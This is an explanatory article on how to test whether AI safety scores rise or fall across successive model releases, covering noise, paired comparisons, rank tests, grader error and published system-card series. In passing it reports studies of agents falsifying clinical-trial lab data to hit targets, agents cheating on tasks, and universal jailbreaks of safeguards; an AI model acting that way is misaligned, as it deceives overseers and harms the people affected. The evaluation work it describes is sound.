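# Testing for trends in AI safety scores across model releases when the noise is as large as the steps

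## What does it mean to say that a safety score is trending across model releases?

A safety evaluation is a standardised test of how an AI model behaves when a user's request or the model's situation gives it a chance to do harm. The evaluator runs the model on a fixed set of prompts, grades each answer by a written rule and averages the grades into one number, the safety score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and outside testers publish their own. When several models from one product line have taken the same test, readers compare the scores in order of release to see whether they are rising or falling. Statisticians have standard methods for judging whether a sequence of measurements tends to rise or fall, but these methods are hard to apply to safety scores because the sequences are short and the change from one model to the next is often no larger than the measurement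 error.

### How graded answers become a score

The simplest safety score is a refusal rate. *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, defines it as the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses. A model that refused everything would score 100 percent, so the company also sends harmless requests on the same subjects and gives credit for answering them. Some graders also give partial credit, as in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark of risky prompts. A language model gives each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance, and the benchmark score is the mean.

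Tests of agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with files and software tools, need a more elaborate scoring rule. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, built 40 scenarios in which an agent is under pressure to hit a performance target. In one, the agent must recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 in the database qualify, and the agent has the access needed to change the others' laboratory results. Each scenario comes in two wordings, which makes 80 runs per model. Up to four language models read the record of each run and rate the severity of the agent's misconduct from 0 to 5. A median rating of 3 or more counts as a violation, and the score is the percentage of runs with a violation.

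Lower is safer on that scale, as it is for the reward-hacking score in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results. That score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026, scored 0.8 and 8.0 percent. Since a rising refusal rate is an improvement but a rising cheating rate is not, anyone who compares trends across benchmarks first has to make the scales run in the same direction.

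A safety score is an average over a limited number of answers, however elaborate the grading. The score would vary somewhat if the test were run again with new answers or with other prompts of the same kind, and this variation is the noise.

### Release series, and who reads them

A release series is the list of scores that successive models from one developer or product line earned on the same evaluation, in order of release. A step is the change in score from one release to the next. Trackers such as Gray Swan's, which runs each new release on its benchmarks, produce these series as a by-product. But the series stay short. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes developers' reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks as sparse. The steps can also be small. On HELM Safety, a widely used set of safety tests, most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored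 between 0.90 and 0.98, and according to the survey, current benchmarks may be too coarse to separate them.

People still act on the direction they see. Artificial Analysis wants its index to help "users and decision-makers" choose models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 models in about two years and passed most of the results to government and AI companies. Its public summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, described safeguards as improving, though not for every developer or every type of harmful request. Anthropic called its model Mythos 5.1 a slight regression from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but an improvement over Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. In a separate risk report, it rated overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. In the press, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026)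 relayed a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat.

Researchers draw broader conclusions from improving scores. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026), who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, cited automated audits, in which one AI system tries to draw another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. In these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored as much better aligned than the Claude models from May 2025, and Opus 4.5, from November, scored better still. Leike took this as part of the evidence that the problem increasingly looks solvable. A wider sense that alignment is going well has also changed careers and forecasts. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes one researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, and another, David Dalrymple,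 who cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Neither man relied on a single benchmark, but such changes of mind rest partly on a run of improving results.

### An invented series

Suppose a developer releases five models, A to E, and an evaluator sends each one 500 harmful prompts. The refusal rates are 70, 72, 74, 76 and 78 percent. These numbers are invented, and later sections reuse them because they rise by a steady two points with each release.

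| Release | Refused, of 500 | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | 70% | 2.0 points |
| B | 360 | 72% | 2.0 points |
| C | 370 | 74% | 2.0 points |
| D | 380 | 76% | 1.9 points |
| E | 390 | 78% | 1.9 points |

The standard error is the typical size of the noise in a score. For a share p of n independent answers, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For release A, that is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 500, or about 0.02. Chance alone therefore typically moves the count of refusals by about ten out of 500, and each model differs from the next by exactly ten.

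A step is noisier than either of the scores it connects, because both scores contain error. If the evaluator measured the two models independently, the standard error of the step is the square root of 2² + 2², or about 2.8 points, which is larger than the 2-point step itself. Even if the true refusal rates of A and B were exactly 70 and 72 percent, about one in four repeats of both measurements would fail to show B ahead.

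So no single step in this series is distinguishable from noise, but the difference between A and E is 8 points, nearly three times the standard error of a difference. A reader who compares only consecutive releases will therefore find no established change, even though the scores appear to climb steadily across the whole series.

### Step, direction and speed

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three separate questions as one: whether the latest release scored differently from the one before it, whether scores tend to rise or fall across the whole series, and how fast they are changing.

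The question about the latest step concerns only two models, as do most published comparisons between generations. Li and colleagues ran nine current models and a predecessor of each on the same scenarios. The violation rate fell in five pairs and rose in four, but only two changes were distinguishable from sampling noise, and both were increases, of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. Gemini's fall of 11.8 points was not distinguishable from noise. More test cases can give a clear answer. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.6 on 719 matched combinations of task and supporting software. On 227 of them, the older model was compromised at least once in four runs and the newer one never was, while the reverse happened on only seven.

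However, a difference between two models is a single step, which is not enough to establish a trend. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, put the same 726 hostile prompts to two releases from each of four families. Attacks succeeded more often on the newer GPT and Claude models and less often on the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. "Drift" suggests a continuing change, which two releases per family cannot establish. Li and colleagues describe their mixed results as non-monotonic. That word fits the nine families taken together, but it cannot describe any single family, because a sequence of two scores cannot change direction.

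A safety score can only trend across three or more releases. The trend is monotonic if the score tends to move one way over the series, even if it doesn't move in a straight line or by equal steps. Scores of 70, 71, 77, 77.5 and 78 show a monotonic trend, just as the invented series does, but a series that climbs and then falls back does not. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) reports that pattern for Google's open models, where automated attacks succeeded more often against Gemma 3 than against either its predecessor or its successor.

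The speed of a trend needs a unit, such as points per release or points per month. The invented series gains 2 points per release, but its monthly gain depends on the gaps between releases, which are rarely even. In Leike's example, 130 days separate the May models from Sonnet 4.5 and only 56 days separate Sonnet 4.5 from Opus 4.5, so equal gains at both steps would mean more than double the daily pace in the second interval. Even a large change between two models may reveal little about pace. AISI needed about 40 times as much expert effort to break one model's biological-misuse safeguards as it had needed for another model released six months earlier, but that single comparison is no basis for predicting the result for a third.

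### The vocabulary of a test

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default explanation that we reject only if the evidence against it is strong enough. For a single step between two releases, the null hypothesis is that both models would refuse equally often in the long run and the observed gap is noise. For a trend, it is that release order is unrelated to the scores, so every ordering of the scores was equally likely.

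The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A one-sided p-value counts extreme results in one direction, chosen in advance, while a two-sided p-value counts them in both. For the step from A to B, the one-sided value is about 0.24, meaning that two equally safe models would produce a gain of 2 points or more about a quarter of the time. The two-sided value, which also counts losses of that size, is about 0.48. Someone who would act on a decline as readily as on an improvement needs the two-sided value. Choosing the direction after seeing the scores halves the p-value without adding any evidence. Because the calculation assumes that the models are equally safe, 0.24 is not the probability that they are.

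By convention, analysts declare a difference or trend when the p-value is 0.05 or less. Where none exists, they will still declare one in about one in twenty tests, and each of these is a false alarm. Gray Swan runs 17 benchmarks. If a reader tested an unchanged product line on all 17, and the benchmarks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 58 percent.

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference or trend of a given size when it exists. If the true gain between two models is 2 points and scores are measured as in the invented series, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level has a power of about 11 percent. The test would miss the gain nearly nine times in ten, so "no significant change" between two releases is weak evidence that nothing changed.

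### Why a test of ranks

A rank test uses only the order of the scores, not their sizes. The Mann-Kendall test, the best-known rank test for trends, compares every release with every later one and subtracts the number of falls from the number of rises to test whether scores tend to go up or down. With five releases it uses all ten pairs, so it can detect a trend even when each step is too small to establish on its own. It doesn't assume that the trend is linear or that the releases are evenly spaced. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the result as long as their order stays the same. This is useful when scores are close to a ceiling, where a gain from 96 to 98 percent may be a greater achievement than one from 70 to 72.

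Because it ignores the size of the differences, it is unsuitable for the other two questions. Scores of 70, 74, 78, 84 and 77 rise in eight pairs out of ten, though the newest model is 7 points worse than the one before it, a drop well outside the noise. As for speed, scores of 70.0, 70.1, 70.2, 70.3 and 70.4 give exactly the same result as the invented series. The calculation does not use the standard error, so a run of differences too small to measure reliably counts as much as a run of large ones.

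### What the errors cost

In statistics, a false alarm is any finding of a change that did not happen, whether a decline or an improvement. After a false finding that safety has declined, a developer may hold back a sound model, or train it to refuse more and lose some of the harmless answers that Artificial Analysis also counts in its index. After a false finding of improvement, a company may remove a filter or an outside check because the new models seem not to need it, and a funder may move money to another problem.

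Missing a real decline is the other way to get false reassurance, and probably the more common one in short series, where tests have low power and readers can mistake "no significant trend" for evidence that safety hasn't declined. Missing a real improvement does less harm, though it can keep people on an older, less safe model.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. If the analyst of the invented series required a p-value below 0.01 instead of 0.05 for a single step, false alarms would fall from one in twenty to one in a hundred, but the chance of detecting a true 2-point gain would fall from 11 percent to about 3 percent.

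## How noisy is a single safety score, and how small a change can it detect?

The standard errors in the invented series come from the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), which can be derived from the variance of a single answer. If a refusal counts as 1 and anything else as 0, that variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p). The variances of independent answers add up, so the number of refusals in n answers has variance np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this variance.

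Because n is under the square root, halving the error takes four times as many prompts. For tests that give partial credit, such as *AIR-BENCH Live*, the evaluator replaces p(1 − p) with the variance of the grades. Using p(1 − p) for these tests overstates the error, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found this mistake in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models.

For two models measured independently, the variances add again, so the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For the step from A to B, that is 2.9 points, calculated from the unrounded errors. A difference reaches a two-sided p-value of 0.05 when it is 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 5.6 points here. This is the measurement's resolution, the smallest difference that can be distinguished from noise, and it is poor for a series that moves in steps of 2 points. An evaluator can improve the resolution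 without writing new prompts, but some kinds of error make the true resolution worse than the formula gives.

### Question noise and answer noise

The noise has two sources, the choice of prompts and the model's answers to them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the resulting errors data noise and prediction noise; question noise and answer noise are plainer names. Their variances add up exactly:

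total variance = variance of the expected score across questions + average variance of the answers to each question

If the model refuses prompt i with probability pᵢ, and the average of these probabilities is p, the question part is the average of (pᵢ − p)² and the answer part is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). They add up to p(1 − p), the quantity in the first formula. For example, one model might refuse every prompt 70 percent of the time, while another always refuses 70 percent of the prompts and never refuses the rest. Both would score about 70 percent with the same standard error. But the first model has only answer noise, while the second would get the same score every time the same test was run.

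Real models fall in between. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, at four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts drew different verdicts (refusal, partial answer or compliance) in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B at the highest temperature, the verdict changed within five runs on 23.6 percent of prompts. Since the variance of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.25, a rough calculation attributes about a third of the variance in that model's refusal rate to answer noise and the rest to the choice of prompts.

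Asking each question K times and averaging the results divides the answer variance by K and leaves the question variance unchanged. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The evaluator has to calculate the standard error from the n question averages, because treating all K × n answers as independent would make the score look more precise than it is.

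Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce answer noise. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so an answer it would otherwise give 60 percent of the time becomes certain. In a true-or-false version of the same example, this removes the answer noise but triples the question variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found about the same total noise on a coding test at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2.

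Question noise, the error that comes from the choice of prompts, matters only if the claim is about how the model treats harmful requests in general, not just these 500 prompts. NIST, the US standards institute, calls accuracy on the fixed set of prompts benchmark accuracy and accuracy on such requests in general generalized accuracy, and advises evaluators to say which one they are estimating. Readers of safety scores nearly always want generalized accuracy.

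### Paired comparison

Some prompts are hard for every model. If the evaluator sends two models the same prompts, an unlucky draw lowers both scores and largely drops out of the difference between them. A paired comparison makes use of this by subtracting one model's grade from the other's on each prompt and calculating the standard error from those differences. In symbols:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

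The covariance term is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts. It comes entirely from the questions, since the randomness in one model's answers is independent of the randomness in the other's. Pairing therefore reduces question noise, while repeated answers reduce answer noise, so the two methods work best together. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, and two models that each solve about half of them.

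| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Across many pairs of models, Wang also found that the paired error with one answer per question is usually close to the standard error of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/n). For the invented series, that would be about 2 points instead of 2.9. Wang's data come from tests that score whether answers are correct, mostly in coding and mathematics, so the rule is an untested first guess for refusals.

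With yes-or-no grades, a paired comparison depends only on the prompts where the models disagree. Let b be the number of prompts that release B refused and A answered, and c the number that A refused and B answered. McNemar's test gives the probability that a fair coin tossed b + c times would split at least as unevenly as b to c. Release B refused ten more prompts than A, which is consistent with many values of b and c. If the split is 12 to 2, the two-sided p-value is 0.013. If it is 20 to 10, the p-value is 0.10, and at 45 to 35 it is about 0.3. The same 2-point gain can therefore be strong or weak evidence of a real change, and the two published scores are not enough to tell which. The V³AST-Bench comparison of two Claude models was decisive because its split was 227 to 7.

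Readers who have only the published totals must use the unpaired formula. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which introduces free software for these tests, applies that formula to nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After adjusting for 36 comparisons, it found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were indistinguishable from noise. These three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points, and a paired test might have distinguished some of them from noise.

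Much of current practice goes back to Miller's paper, which presented methods long familiar in other sciences for use with language models. It recommends that evaluators report a standard error with every score and correct that error when questions come in related groups. It also recommends averaging repeated answers (or using the model's own probabilities for each answer), comparing models question by question, and calculating in advance how small a difference the test can detect.

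The correction for related questions can be large. Ten rewordings of one harmful request give the evaluator less information than ten separate requests, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If questions come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. In Miller's data, the corrected standard error on one reading test was three times the naive one. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a large pool. The standard deviation of scores across draws was 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Safety tests often contain groups of related questions too. For instance, Li and colleagues' agent benchmark uses every scenario twice.

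### Small test sets

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 assumes that scores from repeated tests would follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. This is a good approximation with thousands of prompts but a bad one with dozens. The problem is most obvious when the score is near 0% or 100%. For example, if an agent misbehaves in none of 20 runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 20 runs can't prove that it never misbehaves.

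Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results from known success rates and counted how often a nominal 95 percent interval contained the true rate. The intervals used the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies. They contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time on 100-question tests, and less often on smaller tests. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers, were also too narrow.

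Two easy replacements performed well. One is the Wilson interval, a standard option in statistical software. The other assumes that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the data to give a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. For no misbehaviour in 20 runs, both give an upper limit of about 16 percent. To compare two models, the evaluator can draw a few thousand values from each model's Beta distribution and look at the differences. Bowyer and colleagues also give a version for paired comparisons and one for grouped questions. For grouped questions, their version was the only method they tried whose intervals had the stated coverage at every sample size.

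Better intervals do not make a small test more precise. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, studied methods for choosing a small subset of a large benchmark to represent the whole. With ten questions, no method correctly ranked two models that were 2 points apart more than 65 percent of the time. Telling apart models of similar ability often took 250 questions, and at that size choosing questions at random worked about as well.

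### Rare harms

As models improve, many safety tests end up counting rare events. The standard error shrinks as the harm rate approaches zero, but the changes that matter shrink faster. Suppose a model produces harmful output on 1 percent of prompts and its successor halves that rate. On a test of 520 prompts, the older model will produce about five harmful outputs and the newer one two or three. Chance alone typically moves the older model's count by about two, so the test will often miss the improvement.

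Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight widely used safety suites to detect this change, a halving of the harm rate from 1 percent. Power ranged from 14.9 percent for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3 percent for SafetyBench, with 2,100. For AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, it was 22.6 and 18.7 percent. Kaur assumed the same harm rate for every suite, so the results differ only because the suites differ in size. XSTest measures how often models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The percentages therefore show the power of a test of a given size and are little guide to the quality of these eight suites.

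The number of prompts needed follows from the standard error. To have 80 percent power, a test needs a true difference of about 2.5 standard errors if it looks for change in one direction, or 2.8 if it looks in both. Solving for n gives, for the one-sided case:

n = 6.18 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 percent requires 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. Detecting a halving from 0.1 percent requires about 37,000 with a one-sided test. At a harm rate of 8 percent, by contrast, half of the suites had adequate power.

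Putting an upper limit on one model's harm rate takes far fewer prompts than comparing two models. If n independent prompts produce no harmful output, the harm rate is below roughly 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For AdvBench's 520 prompts, that limit is 0.57 percent, which is low enough to rule out a rate of 1 percent at the same confidence level. But a model with a true rate of 0.1 percent would also produce no harmful output on AdvBench 59 percent of the time. Two successive releases that both produce no harmful output may therefore have harm rates that differ tenfold.

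Evaluators can get by with fewer trials if they try harder to elicit harm in each one. Kaur considers a hypothetical attack campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, that is as much evidence of safety as a clean run on about 4,400 fixed prompts. This assumes each prompt draws harm 0.1 percent of the time from an unsafe model and 0.05 percent of the time from an acceptable one. An entire campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the attacker sends, because each message builds on the last.

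The unit of counting matters for ordinary tests too. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, as Kaur recounts, gave four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each. Four in 328 is the rate of prompts that drew at least one harmful response. Users experience the rate per response, which the report does not give enough detail to calculate. If a developer moves from one response per prompt to five, the per-prompt rate will go up even if the model hasn't changed.

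### Errors that more prompts do not remove

Every formula so far takes the grades as correct. In most safety tests another language model assigns them, and its mistakes do not average out as the test grows. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true score and the expected raw score. Applied to refusals, let q₁ be the share of true refusals that the grader recognises and q₀ the share of non-refusals that it recognises as such. Then:

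expected raw score = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true score + (1 − q₀)

With a grader that has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the values in their main example, a true rise from 70 to 78 percent would appear as a rise from 72 to 76.8, which is two fifths smaller. The models stay in the right order as long as the grader's error rates stay the same, but those rates may change. If a new release refuses as often as before but words its harmful answers more cautiously, so that q₀ falls to 0.65, its score will rise from 72 to 73.5.

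Lee and colleagues correct the distortion by having people grade a sample of the answers, estimating q₀ and q₁ from that sample, and inverting the formula. The correction adds its own error. In one of their cases, getting an interval less than 10 points wide took about 200 hand-graded answers, even with an unlimited supply of machine-graded ones. A sample of that size can reveal a bad grader but is too small to detect a 2-point change between releases.

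Even the wording of the grader's instructions can have a large effect on the score. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 HarmBench requests and had one grading model judge them under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. Results for copyrighted-text requests were by far the most sensitive to the wording. Zhang had no human grades for comparison, so the experiment cannot show which wording was right.

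Zhang's table of results shows how far such choices move the difference between two models, which is what matters for a release series. Across the 12 versions, GLM-5's rate varied by nearly 19 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 17, but the two mostly rose and fell together. The gap between them ranged from 7.2 points in one direction to 1.8 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Keeping one grader for the whole series therefore removes most of this error, though the remaining error is still larger than the steps in the invented series. An evaluator who changes graders partway through risks shifting the scores by the full range seen across versions.

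Replacing the whole scoring method distorts scores even more. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models on every combination of five benchmarks' prompts and scoring methods. On one set of prompts, one method rated 97 percent of answers unsafe and another rated about 12 percent unsafe. Changing the scoring method typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 points versus 9.9), although they treat this comparison as suggestive because it covers only 13 models. Graders seem to agree best on plain refusals. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two graders agreed almost perfectly about which harmless requests a model had refused (a correlation of 0.99) but much less about harmful compliance in borderline answers (0.36).

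Safety scores also depend on question format. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) cites a finding by Gringras that scores shift by 5 to 20 points when the same items change from multiple choice to open-ended.

Evaluators cannot see some settings, such as the current date that many AI services insert into the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a user's message. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on standard tests and varied only that date, using every day of 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst day reached 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics, but a typical day's effect was much smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the best and worst days were 2.1 points apart, with a standard deviation under 0.8 points. No date was better in general, and scores did not drift over the year. None of the tests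 measured safety, so the size of the effect on refusals is unknown. The date is still a plausible source of error in a release series because evaluators test each model on a different day. Adding prompts on the same day would not reduce this error.

### Calculating the resolution of one evaluation

An evaluator who has the individual grades can combine these components into a single figure for each pair of releases.

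1. Send both models the same prompts, several times each, with the same grader and settings.
2. Average each model's grades on each prompt, subtract one model's average from the other's, and calculate the standard error from those differences.
3. If the prompts come in related groups, multiply the standard error by the square root of the design effect, using the correlation of the differences within groups.
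4. Regrade the answers under several reasonable wordings of the grader's instructions, and find the standard deviation of the gap between the two models. Do the same for any other setting that could have varied, such as the date.
5. Square all these errors, add them and take the square root. Multiply the result by 1.96.

Suppose releases A and B score 70 and 72 percent on 500 prompts. Each model's variance is about 0.21, and we assume that 0.14 comes from questions and 0.07 from answers, roughly the split that Larsen's results imply for Llama. We also assume that the two models' refusal probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts. Pairing then cuts the question variance of the difference from 0.28 to 0.028, while the answer variance stays at 0.14. The paired standard error is √(0.168/500), or 1.8 points. With five answers per prompt, the answer variance falls to 0.028 and the standard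 error to 1.1 points. If the prompts come in families of five with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 1.4, which raises the standard error to 1.3 points. Finally, suppose the gap between the models varies by 1 point with the grader's wording, less than half of what Zhang's data show for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet.

| What the calculation includes | Standard error of the step | Resolution |
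|---|---|---|
| Two independent scores, one answer per prompt | 2.9 points | 5.6 points |
| Same prompts, paired | 1.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Five answers per prompt | 1.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Prompts in families of five | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Wording of the grader's instructions | 1.6 points | 3.1 points |

The smallest change the evaluator can detect is about 3 points, so a 2-point step is still indistinguishable from noise, but a 4-point change over two releases is now detectable. Ten times as many prompts, in families of the same size, would lower this threshold only to 2.1 points, because more prompts don't reduce the noise from the grader. At that stage the money is better spent on checking the grader.

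Resolution is a threshold for the observed difference, so when the true difference is exactly that size, the observed one will fall short half the time. A real change must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 4.5 points in this example, to be detected in four comparisons out of five. Resolution also varies between pairs of models. It usually shrinks as scores approach 0 or 100 percent and grows when the two models fail on different prompts. An evaluator who wants a single value for a whole series, such as a tolerance for counting two scores as tied, should therefore calculate the resolution for every pair and use one of the larger results.

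## What do the published series of safety scores look like?

The invented series has five releases, one fixed set of prompts, and a known standard error for every score. Few published series have all three. Whether a trend test is useful for a real series depends on how many comparable releases it contains, whether the evaluator gives error bars, how coarsely the evaluator rounds the scores, and whether the safety test stayed the same throughout. Below, a step counts as resolved if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

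### System cards

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, includes a test of harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The score is the share of prompts where the model's response did not help with the harm. The card gives scores to two decimal places, with a ± figure, for the new model and five others. Most models have two scores, one through the programming interface (API) with no system prompt and one on claude.ai, the consumer service, whose system prompt contains safety instructions.

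The six models come from four product lines, and only two of the lines have more than one release.

| Product line and setting | Older release | Newer release | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, API | 97.71% ± 0.13 | 96.65% ± 0.15 | −1.06 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, claude.ai | 98.29% ± 0.11 | 99.20% ± 0.07 | +0.91 points |
| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, API | 95.86% ± 0.24 | 97.09% ± 0.20 | +1.23 points |

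If the ± figures are standard errors, the standard errors of these three steps are 0.20, 0.13 and 0.31 points, and all three steps are much larger than their errors. If the figures are 95 percent margins, the standard errors are about half as large, and the steps are even larger relative to them. So Sonnet became less safe in one setting and safer in the other, and noise doesn't explain either change. Anthropic attributes the fall mainly to conversations about illegal drugs, in which advice on reducing harm sometimes included specific doses. The instructions on claude.ai largely prevented this.

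Errors this small imply a very large test. An error of ±0.15 points at a score of 96.65 percent corresponds to about 14,000 independent responses if it is a standard error, and about 55,000 if it is a 95 percent margin. But the responses may not be independent. Suppose each prompt is translated into the seven languages, and results within each set of seven have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is then 4, which doubles the errors. Both Sonnet steps would still be distinguishable from noise, but the Mythos step would be borderline.

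Smaller tests in the same card are much noisier. For child safety, Anthropic also simulates long conversations and reports, in whole percentages, the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. Without a system prompt, Sonnet's rate fell from 92 to 88 percent, with a ± of 3 on each, so the drop is unresolved. On claude.ai it rose from 85 to 96 percent, and that rise is resolved on either reading of the ±. On single harmful requests about child safety, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 all scored exactly 100 percent.

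A longer series is hard to assemble mainly because an older model's score can change from one card to the next. Anthropic attributes this to routine updates to its evaluations. For Sonnet 5, it substantially revised the simulated conversations about tracking and surveillance. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have no scores on the new version because the company had withdrawn both models after a US export control directive. Even within one table, the Sonnet and Opus scores combine runs with and without extended reasoning, while the Mythos and Fable scores come only from runs with it.

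A reader therefore cannot build a series by copying one number from each successive card. Scores are comparable only when a single card gives them for old and new models together, which limits the series to the models the developer chose to include. In the summary of the card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. This suggests that the Mythos line improved and then slipped, but measuring the size of the second change requires scores from the same version of the test.

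A single series of all Claude models, ordered by date, would be longer but would mix large models with small ones. On most alignment measures, Anthropic found Sonnet 5 better than Sonnet 4.6 but worse than recent Opus and Mythos models. In a combined series, Sonnet 5 would look like a decline, although the Sonnet line had improved.

OpenAI and Google report even fewer results on public safety benchmarks than Anthropic. Stanford HAI checked whether developers reported results on nine responsible-AI benchmarks for seven leading models from 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had results on three, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one (StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test) and Google's Gemini 3 on none. Each of these three models had results on eight of nine capability benchmarks. All three companies also run internal safety tests, but developers rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Stanford HAI also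 cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose about their models from 0 to 100. Claude 4 scored 46, Gemini 2.5 41 and OpenAI's o3 35.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can run many companies' models on one test, but this does not always produce a usable series. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute ran most tasks ten times per model and shows standard errors on some charts, but many of the charts show the best score so far, usually for a capability. A line like this never falls, so it would hide a release that did worse than the one before. The institute also leaves the models unnamed because it wants to show broad trends, not rank developers.

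To test safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests. The experts found one for every system they tested, so a pass-or-fail score would have been the same for all of them. One model's jailbreak took 10 minutes and used a publicly known weakness, while another's took more than seven hours and required a new method, a 40-fold difference in effort. Each system has only one measurement, so the noise is unknown. A 40-fold difference is unlikely to be luck, but a twofold difference could easily be. The apparent rate of progress also depends heavily on which developers and types of request an evaluator compares.

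HELM Safety identifies models by name and averages their results on five benchmarks. Stanford HAI shows the averages to two decimal places, so only nine scores are possible between 0.90 and 0.98, where most recent models fall, and several models share a score. AILuminate, another benchmark in the survey, grades models more coarsely, on five levels from "Poor" to "Excellent". Its jailbreak results identify models only by number, so readers can't tell which ones belong to the same product line.

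Comparing results from one year to the next can also mislead. One leaderboard measures how often models add false information when they summarise a document. Stanford HAI found rates of 1.3 to 2.9 percent among the top models in one edition and 1.8 to 5.4 percent in the next. The two editions cover different models, so the increase is not evidence that any product line got worse.

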